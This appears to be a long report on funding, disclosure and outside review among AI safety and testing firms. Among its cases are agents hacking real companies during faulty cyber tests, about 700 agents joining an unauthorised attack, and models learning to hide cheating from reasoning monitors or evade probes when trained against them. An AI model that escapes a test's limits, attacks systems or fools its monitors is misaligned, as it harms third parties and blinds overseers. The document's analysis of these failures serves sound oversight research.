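MLCommons treated each decision to publish as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm from it. For indiscriminate weapons, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than averages across models. For child sexual exploitation, it hopes to publish each model's results once it can report margins of error, because experts advised that these results would help organisations that respond to such abuse. The automated judges still made too many mistakes. Each hazard also had only 24 original prompts, so one different answer to the unaltered prompts changes a model's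 rate by about four percentage points.

Like Navaie's disclosure ladder, this condition gives a reason for the restriction and a way for it to end. A small testing company could also publish averages without the results for each model, but the averages would hide which customer did badly.

The benchmark's makers have some ties to the industry they assess. Maple's co-authors include people at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, and MLCommons showed preliminary results to members of its working group before publication. But MLCommons gave developers little power to block a result. The maker of an open-weights model could decline publication only if the licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. Outside checking has been modest so far. The only example Maple and colleagues give is a member organisation's review of the attack code.

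### The Irregular incidents

In 2026 Irregular had to report a flaw in its own work that involved several of its customers. One of its test environments had internet access it should not have had, and models from four developers got into real organisations' systems. The facts came out over more than three months.

- May: Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during an Irregular test. Google made no public announcement.
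- Late July: Irregular told the affected developers, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.
- 30 July: Anthropic gave the first public account, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a separate test, the one that led to Hugging Face. Anthropic checked its own records, found three incidents and urged other developers to do the same.
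- By 5 August: OpenAI disclosed that an Irregular test had affected one of its models too. The programmer Simon Willison quoted its statement on his blog that day (Willison, 2026).
- 5 August: Meta confirmed a similar case and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, as Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, had revealed the incident in The Information, citing unnamed people. Irregular replied that it was the same issue Anthropic had disclosed.
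- 7 August: Irregular declined to say whether other customers were affected, according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.
- 14 August: Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, in a post that CyberScoop noted was unsigned.
- 18 September: Google confirmed the May events after a report in the Wall Street Journal. Irregular said they were part of the same issue.
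- 3 November: Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, blamed human error and time pressure.

Irregular opened its 14 August post by saying that it had waited until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly. Google had not commented, although Irregular had told it about the problem in late July. Later in the post, Irregular wrote that the timing had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures, but most readers would have concluded from the opening that every affected developer had come forward. Irregular could have avoided giving that impression, and still protected Google's confidentiality, by writing that some customers had not yet decided whether to comment.

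Google thought it did not need to publicly disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies during a cybersecurity test, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need for an announcement because its safety measures had worked as intended. Google said that Gemini had stopped by itself each time. It made sure that the three companies knew, and it also told the authorities. This informed the people most directly affected but left everyone else with an incomplete picture of how often such tests had gone wrong.

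Irregular's post gave no total for the incidents, only a rate of fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Without the number of simulations, that could mean a few cases or dozens. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward pointed out that incidents can share a cause and still be separate. He also said that outsiders could not disprove anything in the post because it gave no dates for the corrective measures and no tests of whether they had worked. The Record was mistaken in adding that Irregular had not said whether it had notified the third parties, since the post states that the affected parties were told.

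The Record reported that the UK's AI Security Institute published a report in the same month about problems in its own tests. The institute named the models, counted the incidents, said when it detected them and committed to an independent review. It doesn't have to worry about losing customers, which may have made this disclosure easier.

METR's report on the Hugging Face incident is much more specific than Irregular's post. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It estimated how much of their activity was missing from its data, and acknowledged that most of the transcripts were read by AI agents that sometimes made mistakes. OpenAI published its report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day, and METR hadn't seen it beforehand, so readers could compare two accounts.

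The comparison is a little unfair to Irregular. OpenAI had already admitted the incident and chosen to bring in METR, while Irregular was investigating its own mistake and owed confidentiality to several customers. Still, METR's report shows that a developer can protect its secrets and let outsiders publish numbers, dates and the limits of their evidence. Irregular concluded that testers and developers should agree beforehand on how to share transcripts after an incident.

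By November the company had still given few technical details, according to Bloomberg. Lahav said the problem had been solved on the same day that "everything happened". He presumably meant the day Irregular discovered it, since Gemini's breaches took place in May and the developers heard about them in late July. In August Irregular had written that it typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation before a model's release. If its customers, the developers, set those deadlines, they share some responsibility for the time pressure Lahav mentioned, and neither they nor Irregular would gain much by saying so. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they still work with Irregular, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*.

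### New rules for reporting incidents

In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) responded to Meta's incident with a letter calling for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations. Two months later, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA instead published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break their operator's limits. The definition applies whether or not the actions affect an outsider, and the examples include agents exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error. The May events could therefore still count as a control incident even if, as Google argues, its model stopped in time.

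Under the guidance in the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, companies should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those that weren't its final target. They should also share timelines and transcripts with those parties, and pass on lessons to developers and testing firms. After meeting any legal reporting duties, they should voluntarily tell the government about incidents and near misses. They are expected to disclose incidents publicly only when and where the law requires it, so the public could still learn about an incident from the press even if a company follows this advice closely.

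### FrontierMath and a funder's access

A funder can influence a benchmark's credibility without changing the report on it. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, announced FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems it had developed with more than 60 mathematicians. Epoch kept most of the problems private so that developers couldn't train their models on them. It didn't disclose that OpenAI had paid for the work.

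On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems, up from about 2 percent for earlier models. Epoch updated its paper around the same time to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Many readers first heard about the funding in January 2025, from a post on the LessWrong forum. According to the post, some people who had worked on the problems hadn't known about it either.

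Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He confirmed that OpenAI could see many of the problems and solutions, and said it had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, and that Epoch planned to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI. Epoch now describes OpenAI's funding and access on its FrontierMath pages.

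None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the answers. But OpenAI had announced an impressive score on a test whose answers it could see, and outsiders couldn't check a verbal promise. The held-back solutions let Epoch partly check for this by comparing a model's score on those problems with its score on the rest. A large gap would be suspicious, but a small one could easily be chance, since a model that truly solves 25 percent of such problems would often score anywhere from about 19 to 31 percent on a set of 50.

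The mathematicians who contributed problems had a separate complaint. Readers could reconsider o3's score when they learned who had funded the benchmark, but the mathematicians had already done the work. Some might have refused, or asked for more money, if they had known that a leading developer would own the problems.

### What to include in a funding statement

A sentence thanking a company for its "support" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge these cases. A useful funding statement would cover

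- who paid for the work, how much they paid, and the value of any free access or computing;
- any other financial ties, such as shares, grants or sales to the same company, and roughly what part of the tester's income they represent;
- who chose the questions, the models and the period under study, and what they excluded;
- who owns the tests and data, and who could see the questions or answers before publication;
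- who read the draft, whether they could delay or cut it, and whether they removed anything important;
- when the contributors learned about the arrangement; and
- whether a contract still prevents the authors from disclosing any of these facts.

A company that considers a customer's exact payments commercially sensitive could give a range instead, such as 10 to 25 percent of its annual income. Whenever Goodfire publishes a study of Anthropic's models, it could mention that Anthropic owns a small stake in Goodfire without revealing the terms of the investment.

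The statement can be short. In November 2024, if its contract had allowed it, Epoch could have told readers and contributors most of what they needed to know by writing: "OpenAI paid for this benchmark and owns most of the problems. It can see many of the answers. It has promised not to train on them, but we can't verify this."

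## Review by forum comment and public reply

Many readers learned from a LessWrong post who had paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI then had to explain itself in public. Small AI safety companies get much of their criticism through forum posts like this. No editor picks the reviewers, anyone with an account can object, and the company decides whether to answer.

### Who comments and what votes reward

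LessWrong is a public forum about reasoning and AI. Only approved members can post on the Alignment Forum, a linked site, but their posts also appear on LessWrong, where others can comment. The EA Forum serves the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good and whose donors have funded much AI safety research. Commenters on all three include researchers at large developers, employees of the companies under discussion, students and amateurs. Many use pseudonyms, so readers often can't tell how much a commenter knows or whom they work for.

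Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and votes from established users count for more. Comments also have a separate agreement score, so readers can reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject. People don't always use the two scores that way. In a 2023 discussion of Conjecture, one commenter was puzzled by the heavy downvotes on a reply to him that he thought was fair and addressed his concerns. LessWrong also lets readers hide authors' names, which may help those who worry about going easier on famous people.

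Forum comments come quickly. Goodfire published a proposal for using interpretability in training on 5 February 2026, and a critical question about it appeared on LessWrong the next day. One researcher who wanted faster reviews said that peer-reviewed machine learning venues consider four months a good turnaround. But an author who ignores a forum comment faces no formal penalty. The post stays up, and readers have to guess whether the author had no answer, had no time or never saw the question.

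In late 2022 LessWrong's organisers invited alignment researchers to join the site's annual review of posts from 2021. Users had nominated 88 Alignment Forum posts, and a preliminary vote helped decide which ones reviewers would look at first. Posts that were already popular therefore got the most attention, and a careful post that few people had noticed might never get an expert reader.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted that more reviews would help. He expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of research was worth doing, though he thought comments on the details would be more useful. He also thought typical commenters knew too little machine learning to judge the details of a technical paper. Someone replied that reviewers don't need to be better than the author, as long as they make different mistakes. Shah accepted this but still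 didn't expect reviewers to catch much.

Experts review work in detail, but often in private. Shah usually sent comments on papers straight to their authors. He estimated that making his comments public might take ten times as much work, because he would have to explain more to strangers and would hold himself to a higher standard. Some authors also show drafts to colleagues before posting. A lack of public comments therefore doesn't show whether experts have read a post.

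Some posts get close public scrutiny. Shah had written several technical reviews as forum comments in the previous six months or so. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, had also published long dialogues with their critics. One person in the 2022 debate thought the dialogues had changed many readers' minds, though not those of the people arguing.

### Goodfire's proposal

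When a model trains on a piece of text, the training software calculates a gradient, which shows how to change the model so that it makes a smaller error on that text. The model usually learns several things from one text. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, chief scientist Tom McGrath gave the example of simple arithmetic written in pirate slang. A model that trains on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and starts talking like a pirate. McGrath wants developers to be able to keep the arithmetic and discard the slang, and calls this approach "intentional design".

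Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to show what a text teaches. For each feature, it takes the feature's strength h at a token, multiplies it by the overlap between the feature's direction d and the gradient g, and averages the results over all the tokens:

score = average of h × (d · g)

If the score is negative, strengthening the feature would reduce the error, so the text pushes the model to use that feature more. Suppose a text has only one token, where the pirate feature has a strength of 2 and an overlap of −0.3. The score is −0.6, so making the feature 1 percent stronger would reduce the error by about 0.006. In Goodfire's example, the text also promoted features for encouraging language and for sentences beginning with "So", which have little to do with arithmetic.

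Deleting the pirate part of the gradient fails because the model finds another way to learn the same style. McGrath wrote that other algorithms do work, and summed up the principle behind them as "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients). His essay doesn't give a full algorithm, and he called the scoring method "somewhat hacky" and the whole approach very early. Eventually, he would like a language model to watch the training and follow a written set of principles to decide what the new model should learn from each example.

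Goodfire's first demonstration used a simpler method to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. The company trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect probable hallucinations. It then trained the model further, rewarding answers that the probe classified as true. Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire*, a machine-compiled reference page, reports the company's claim that it halved hallucinations.

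In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution interview published on 5 March 2026, McGrath agreed that much of the improvement came from a step that runs while the model answers, rather than from training. When the probe detects a likely error, the system inserts a phrase such as "wait, let me check that", and the model often corrects itself from memory.

### Training against a detector

Benson (2026) asked on LessWrong, in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, whether Goodfire was managing the risks properly. If developers train a model to satisfy a detector, the model may learn to get past the detector and keep the bad behaviour. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz named such training "the most forbidden technique".

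Suppose 200 of a model's 1,000 answers contain a false claim, and a detector catches 180 of them. After the developers train the model against the detector, the detector catches only 18. The model may now give only 20 false answers, of which the detector still catches 90 percent, or it may still give 200, of which the detector now catches 9 percent. The detector's count is the same in both cases, so the developers need another way to find false answers.

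OpenAI's researchers saw something similar with a monitor that read a model's written reasoning. They penalised the model whenever its reasoning showed a plan to cheat on a task, and at first it cheated less. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, recounted that the cheating came back with more training, but the model's reasoning no longer showed it.

Many safety researchers hope to use interpretability as a final test of advanced models, and McGrath described this as Anthropic's plan. The test would be most valuable for catching a model that behaves well only because it detects that people are watching. If developers have already trained the model to produce good results on interpretability tools, passing the test is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

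Benson thought choosing among the parts of a gradient might be different enough to avoid the problem, but wasn't sure. The highest-scoring comment on *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, by the user JBlack, argued that this approach would work only if Goodfire could correctly interpret every part, because otherwise the pressure would move to the parts that nobody understands. An SAE always leaves such a part, the error term ε, and McGrath's essay acknowledges that current tools miss some of the structure in a model.

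Steven Byrnes offered no opinion on Goodfire but thought some designs of this kind could be safe. He said people feel distress when they merely believe a friend is suffering, even far away. In his view, the brain is rewarding or penalising its own beliefs, yet compassion doesn't fade with age. Another commenter, khafra, compared Goodfire's plan to a clever design for a perpetual motion machine.

By mid-March the question had five comments, two of them Benson's own and none from Goodfire. McGrath had answered similar criticism elsewhere on LessWrong, but someone who read only this thread wouldn't have known that.

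### Goodfire's evidence

McGrath agreed that the crude version, in which the gradient passes through the probe, fails because the gradient then specifies exactly how to change the model's internal activity to evade the probe. Goodfire instead ran the probe on a frozen copy of the original model and gave the model in training only a score. That model could fool the probe only by finding wording that misled it on the frozen copy, and making fewer false claims turned out to be easier. Goodfire reports that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. When the team trained for too long, the answers became incoherent before the model learned to fool the probe.

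This is reasonable evidence, because Goodfire could also find false answers by having a separate model check them with a web search. Deception is much harder to check, since nobody can look up whether a model is hiding its intentions. Goodfire's Dan Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that he wouldn't recommend using these methods to make a model less deceptive, and that there might be purposes for which nobody should ever use them.

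FAR AI, a non-profit research group, published experiments a few days after Goodfire released its hallucination results. According to McGrath and Balsam, several of FAR AI's set-ups taught models to hide their behaviour. Passing gradients through the probe failed at once, and a poor probe gave the model a much weaker incentive to behave better. So JBlack was probably wrong to think developers must understand every part of a model, but success depends on details that an outsider can't judge from an essay.

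McGrath suggested using some interpretability tools for training and keeping others for testing. Training tools have to take little compute because they run constantly, while tests before release can be slow and thorough. Suppose each set of tools misses 10 percent of bad behaviour. Training will tend to push the model towards the behaviour that the training tools miss. The testing tools will still catch 90 percent of that behaviour if their weaknesses are unrelated to those of the training tools, but none of it if their weaknesses are the same. McGrath acknowledged that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models store information. He called all such solutions hypothetical and wanted extensive testing before anyone used them on a frontier model.

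### Nanda's defence

In a forum post that Longterm Wiki attributes to him, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind defended research on using a model's internals in training. He said this was a normal topic in AI safety and that he, FAR AI and researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme had all worked on it. The approach might let developers train for things that are hard to judge from behaviour, such as whether a model did something for the right reason.

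Nanda also argued that critics were holding this technique to a special standard. All training puts pressure on some imperfect measure of what people want. Most researchers accept such pressure on a model's behaviour but not on its written reasoning, and he saw no fundamental reason to rule it out for internal activity before anyone had done the experiments. He added that interpretability hadn't yet proved its worth as a final test, and that he knew of no lie detector he trusted.

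Nanda expected some versions of these methods to be more dangerous than others. Gradient descent usually finds the easiest way to reduce the error, so the detector has to be very robust if defeating it is the only way to do well. If the model can do just as well by behaving as intended, the detector only needs to make cheating harder than that. He was more worried about retraining a probe every hundred steps or so, because each new probe would push the model further towards activity that no probe can read. He was relaxed about using these methods to improve a model's coding style.

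Nanda had argued in his post that frontier developers were unlikely to adopt such methods soon, because fitting them into their training systems would be very hard. In the comments, one reader asked why a developer couldn't simply run a probe on each answer and add its output to the reward. Nanda conceded that this would be only "fairly annoying", and another commenter thought it would take a few days at most. The exchange weakened one of his reasons for thinking the research carried little immediate risk.

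A commenter who shared the critics' concern said Nanda had answered the wrong objection. The complaint was that Goodfire seemed to be planning to get paid to help frontier developers train on internals before anyone knew how to keep a separate test. Another reader expected developers to adopt any useful method unless someone had shown that it made models hide things. If so, a company that sells the method could do harm even if its own research is careful, because its customers may be less careful.

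Nanda thought Goodfire's main business was something other than helping to train frontier models, partly because its known customers wanted help with scientific models. His critic couldn't see how else investors would make money from a company worth more than $1 billion, but admitted to being confused about it.

### McGrath's commitments

In *TheManxLoiner's Shortform*, TheManxLoiner asked whether Goodfire's new $150 million funding round was important for interpretability. One commenter answered that it mattered mildly, mainly because there was now a company whose purpose was to measure misalignment and then train against the measurement, which would probably make interpretability harder. McGrath replied to this concern in the thread.

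McGrath wrote that he would endorse using the technique in a risky setting, such as a frontier training run, only if researchers found a strong solution for separating training from testing. He also committed Goodfire to not working on self-improving superintelligence. The commenter welcomed both statements and said the first had substantially changed their view, but asked whether Goodfire would refuse to sell to the leading developers, since they openly aim to build self-improving systems.

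McGrath thought they were unlikely to become major customers. There are only a few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and any of them could probably build the technology itself after learning how it worked. But he did not rule them out. Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools, which he considered almost certainly harmless, or modest methods for improving a model's behaviour. And if Goodfire found a training method that met his standards, the method would be useless unless somebody applied it to the models that mattered.

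These are sensible reasons, but McGrath's promise is still weaker than the one the commenter wanted. He stated a condition for his own endorsement but didn't say who would decide whether Goodfire had met it. The company's marketing was also ambiguous. On the day his essay appeared, Goodfire's *Our Series B* advertised partnerships with teams building "high-stakes or frontier systems", which could mean scientific models as well as chatbots.

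The commenter expected a large developer to buy Goodfire, and OpenAI later considered doing so. Goodfire has since agreed to assess OpenAI's models. This is consistent with what McGrath said, because assessing a model is different from training it, but it means Goodfire is now working with a leading developer.

In the March interview, McGrath said that before anyone used the technique on a frontier model, he would want serious auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden flaw and another tries to find it. The results would have to show that auditors could find problems at least as well as before. He also said that Goodfire doesn't publish everything at once, partly for commercial reasons and partly because a company that had published every step but the last would have no "line of retreat" if the research turned out to be dangerous.

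Balsam argued that Goodfire had a commercial reason to be careful, since it also sells monitoring tools that would stop working if its training methods made models unreadable. That is a reason to protect its own tools, but not necessarily those that others use for testing.

In June Goodfire introduced "predictive data debugging", which aims to show, before training begins, what a model will learn from preference data (pairs of answers with one marked as better). The company said it had found hallucinations and broken safety guardrails in existing datasets. A developer who corrects the data beforehand isn't rewarding the model for getting past a detector, so this version of the idea may avoid much of the objection.

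### Non-disparagement agreements

The same commenter gave another reason to distrust Goodfire, saying it had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements (promises not to criticise the company), some of them secret. If the agreement is secret, a former employee can't say that it exists, and readers may take their silence for approval.

McGrath called the concern fair. He didn't think it was appropriate to discuss the details there, but said Goodfire no longer had non-disparagement terms in its default paperwork. He accepted that this was a barrier to trust and hoped the company's future actions would show it could be trusted. His answer implied the default paperwork had once included such terms. He didn't say whether people who had already signed were still bound, whether they could disclose that they had signed, or whether the company still used the terms in individual cases.

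Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, had given a fuller answer to a similar complaint in 2024. He said Anthropic was removing the non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements, and that anyone who had signed them could now say so, even if a confidentiality clause had forbidden it. This doesn't by itself free a former employee to criticise the company, but readers can ask whether someone has signed and, if so, give less weight to that person's praise or silence.

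Forum users have also collected this information. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed prominent people who might have signed agreements with OpenAI. Chris Painter, Geoffrey Irving and Remco Zwetsloot replied that they hadn't signed, and Beth Barnes said that OpenAI had recently released her from her agreement, so the post's author took all four off the list. This method works best for people with public reputations to protect. Someone who leaves a small company may have more to fear, because even an anonymous critic would be easy to identify. Goodfire, for example, had only about 39 employees in early 2026, according to Longterm Wiki.

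### The critique of Conjecture

The dispute over Goodfire was mostly about one research proposal, but a review posted on the EA Forum in June 2023 covered a whole organisation, Conjecture. A small anonymous group posted it as the second in a series on AI safety groups. The reviewers showed Conjecture a draft, asked several experienced researchers for comments, and published the company's reply with the review.

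The reviewers judged most of Conjecture's public research poor. In their view, it consisted largely of isolated observations, with unclear assumptions and examples that seemed chosen to fit. They thought all of it combined would not meet the standard of a single workshop paper, and that the company had hired more than 20 people before finding a promising direction. They also saw no clear plan to stop investors' interest in profit from overriding safety. They worried that the secrecy policy concentrated power in Connor Leahy, who they thought could overturn the policy.

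The reviewers also questioned Leahy's trustworthiness. They said Conjecture had described itself to investors as more focused on products than it had to safety funders, and had exaggerated its standing when dealing with people in government. They withheld details of some of these charges because their sources had asked for confidentiality, and acknowledged that this made it hard for Conjecture to respond. They recommended that funders give the company no more money until it had dealt with the problems, and that most people prefer to work elsewhere.

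Conjecture's leaders called the review a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. They agreed their research output had been weak and noted they had already said so publicly. They claimed most of the review came from confidential discussions with funders in August 2022. They offered to debate any part of their strategy in public and asked the reviewers to rewrite the review as questions. The reviewers replied that over 90 percent of it came from public information and their own opinions.

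The reviewers did, however, remove a reference to a private conversation and some details of Conjecture's growth plans, soften the tone, and make it clearer that Leahy had publicly admitted an error from his student days. After readers objected to the advice about working at Conjecture, the reviewers described the alternatives they preferred and the kind of person who might still do well there. They marked each significant change with a footnote.

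One reader defended Conjecture at length. The company had been running short projects in search of a big success and had labelled many of the results as preliminary, so the reader thought it was unfair to judge them as conference papers. Shah asked how else funders should choose between groups, since anyone can claim to be looking for a big success. The reader then no longer thought the recommendation was unjustified, but thought the reviewers should have worded it differently.

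The reader had also pointed out that Conjecture's short projects had influenced other researchers, citing its work on sparse coding as an example. Lee Sharkey led that work, which was an early use of SAEs on language models. He had left Conjecture by the time of the review. He helped to found Apollo Research and now works at Goodfire, which has released its own SAEs. The reviewers had chosen three other publications as representative of Conjecture's output. Their general judgement may still have been right, but the example shows how hard it is to tell soon after publication which exploratory work will matter.

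### What would settle the disputes

Both companies replied to the commenters. Goodfire's replies were more useful, partly because McGrath was answering specific questions under his own name, while Conjecture was answering a long list of charges from people it couldn't identify. Anonymity probably made the criticism of Conjecture possible, since the critics worked in the same small field, but it also kept readers from checking whether the critics had a stake in the outcome. In both cases, the most important disagreements were about facts that only the companies, or people who had dealt with them, could confirm.

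| Disputed question | What the discussion produced | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do Goodfire's training methods leave other detectors working? | Conditions for using them on frontier models | Tests of the trained models with detectors that Goodfire did not choose |
| Will Goodfire help frontier developers train their models this way? | Reasons to think it unlikely, but no promise | Its contracts |
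| Does Goodfire still restrict what former employees say? | A statement about its default paperwork | The earlier agreements, or a public release for everyone who signed |
| Did Conjecture give investors and safety funders different accounts? | Conflicting second-hand reports | The presentations it gave to each |

The reader who defended Conjecture had heard from current and former employees that Leahy was very direct with investors about reducing the risk of catastrophe. The reviewers had heard otherwise from people who had spoken to the investors or to Conjecture's leaders. Neither side could name its sources, so more comments wouldn't have settled the disagreement. The reader eventually said it was impossible to judge who was right.

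Outsiders can, however, investigate the first question without Goodfire's permission. They can train a probe on an open-weights model, use it as a training reward, and see whether other detectors still work afterwards. Nanda thought it would be easy to show that a particular method makes a model hide things, and said he would probably give the project to a trainee. He thought it would be harder to show that the damage affects a tool anyone needs, because researchers don't yet know which interpretability tools are reliable enough to depend on.

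## Replication and testing by outsiders

Outsiders can run Nanda's probe experiment without anything from Goodfire, but they usually depend on what a company has released to check its published results.

### Three kinds of check

The quickest check is to run the company's code on its data. If the results match the published figures, those figures came from that code, but rerunning the code repeats any mistakes in it. An outsider who writes new code from the published description is less likely to repeat those mistakes, and learns whether the description was complete. Outsiders can also test whether the claim holds for another model, dataset or task.

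| Check | What the outsider needs | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same code | Code, data, settings and software versions | The published numbers are wrong, or some file or setting is missing |
| Repeat the result with new code | A full description of the method, and data that the outsider can get or generate | The original had a bug, the new code has one, or the description left something out |
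| Test the claim in new conditions | A precise claim, plus the weights or hosted access if the claim is about a particular tool | The claim is narrower than it sounded, though it may still be true of the original case |

Outsiders can test Goodfire's sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Llama in new conditions because Goodfire released the weights. They can't rerun the training, because Goodfire published the equations but no training code. In 2024 the founders of Gray Swan, a security company, published a defence against misuse together with open weights, and other researchers later reported getting past it.

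### Conjecture's interim report

In mid-December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which they labelled an interim research report. They wanted to separate the overlapping concepts, or features, in a network's activity. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so they began with toy data whose features they chose themselves. They used random directions as the features, twice as many as the data had dimensions, and made each data point by adding up a few of them. Some features occurred more often than others, and some tended to occur together. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the data and compared the directions it learned with the true ones.

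A forum post from June 2023, *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*, illustrates the problem with a small example. Suppose the hidden features are the three axes of ordinary space and every data point combines two of them. The points lie on three planes, and someone who saw enough points could find the axes, which are the lines where the planes cross. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to solve a similar problem with hundreds of overlapping features.

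Conjecture scored the result by mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). For each true feature f, the researchers found the learned direction d that was closest to it and recorded the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. They then averaged over all N true features:

MMCS = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

If the closest matches to two true features have cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.60, the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) is their average, 0.79. On the toy data, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovered nearly all the true features when it had one to eight times as many features as the data and a suitable sparsity penalty, which could vary by about a factor of ten. This slightly surprised the researchers, because an SAE could have reconstructed the data well using the wrong directions.

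The same method gave unclear results on a small six-layer language model. The model's true features weren't known, so the researchers compared SAEs of different sizes with each other. They reasoned that two SAEs that had both found the true features should agree, while SAEs that had missed them could differ in many ways. On the toy data, agreement peaked at the right size. On the language model, SAEs of different sizes often learned quite different features, and two other diagnostics also differed from the toy results. Conjecture said it couldn't tell whether it had found the model's real features. It published anyway so that others could start work, and left out the code to save effort.

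### Repeating the toy result

Outsiders soon rebuilt the toy experiment. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, posted on 2 June 2023, describes new code its authors put on GitHub because Conjecture's was proprietary. They repeated three of the original analyses: recovery scores, dead feature counts and the agreement between SAEs of different sizes. They also reported that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and the researcher Adam Shai had each replicated the work. Ten days later, the anonymous review on the EA Forum judged most of Conjecture's public research to be poor.

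Sharkey answered the replicators' questions, and another researcher supplied part of the code for generating the data. Their success shows that the toy result didn't depend on a bug in Conjecture's SAE code, but it doesn't show that someone could have repeated the result from the post alone.

None of this settled whether SAEs worked on real language models. The replicators planned to try small transformers next, then score the features automatically and move to larger models.

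### Two papers in 2023

By autumn 2023, two teams had published work on real models.

| | Conjecture, 2022 | Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 | Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Its own, with six layers | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, both public | A transformer with a single layer |
| Activity studied | Neurons inside the layers | Mainly the running total passed between layers | The layer's 512 neurons |
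| Main change | – | Automatic scoring of features, and tests of their effect on the model's output | Much more data (8 billion activations) and SAEs with up to about 131,000 features |
| Result on the language model | Unclear | Features easier to interpret than the alternatives, especially in early layers | Many interpretable features |

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues said they were building on Sharkey's work. They simplified the sparse autoencoder by using the same directions to detect a feature and to rebuild the activation, and they released their code.

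To score a feature, they gave a language model some passages on which the feature was active and asked for a description. The model then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity, so a useless description scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The first five features in one layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The description "Legal terms and court case references" sounds like a clear concept but scored only 0.19.

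They compared averages over 150 features with those for the model's original coordinates, random directions and two standard statistical methods. The SAE features did much better in the early layers. By layer 4, one of the statistical methods did about as well, and in the last layer the SAE features were barely better than the alternatives.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the features affected the model's behaviour. They used prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should finish with "Bob". They then ran the model on the same prompt with a different name, such as Vanessa, and copied the strengths of a few features from that run into the original run. To change the model's predictions by a given amount, they needed to copy fewer SAE features than components from a standard statistical method. This was stronger evidence than readable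 descriptions, but it came from one simple task.

The paper wasn't fully independent of Conjecture's report, because Sharkey, who had since moved to Apollo Research, supervised the project and co-authored the paper. It passed formal review, and ICLR published it as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), with the authors in a different order.

Conjecture's influence on Anthropic is harder to judge. The interim report started from Anthropic's earlier work on how networks represent more features than they have dimensions. Bricken had commented on a draft of the report and later replicated its toy result, but Anthropic's team treated it as a parallel investigation. Sharkey estimated that the report had sped up this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months.

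### Building on an unfinished report

Other people could use the interim report because the method was simple and the toy data was easy to generate. Conjecture also described how it had made the data and made clear which part had worked and which hadn't. Two years later, Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* listed the report first among its sources on SAEs.

The rough state of the work also caused problems. In a comment about the report's outcomes, Sharkey said it was "pretty silly" that he had divided the sparsity penalty by the number of features in the SAE. If an SAE doubles in size and the total strength of its active features stays the same, this division halves the penalty, so the researcher has to double the coefficient to compensate. The report had presented the need for larger coefficients in larger SAEs as a complication of the method, but at least part of it probably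 came from this division. Sharkey recalled that Logan Smith, a co-author of the 2023 paper, found the problem while working on that project.

Sharkey also regretted publishing an estimate that a model with 256 dimensions had over 100,000 features, a ratio of about 400 to 1. The report gave "very weak, tentative evidence" for it. At the same ratio, a single layer of Llama 3.3 70B would have more than 3 million features, about 50 times as many as Goodfire's SAE appears to have. Sharkey thought many people had read too much into the estimate despite the warnings, and he strongly suspected that the SAEs behind it had not been trained for long enough.

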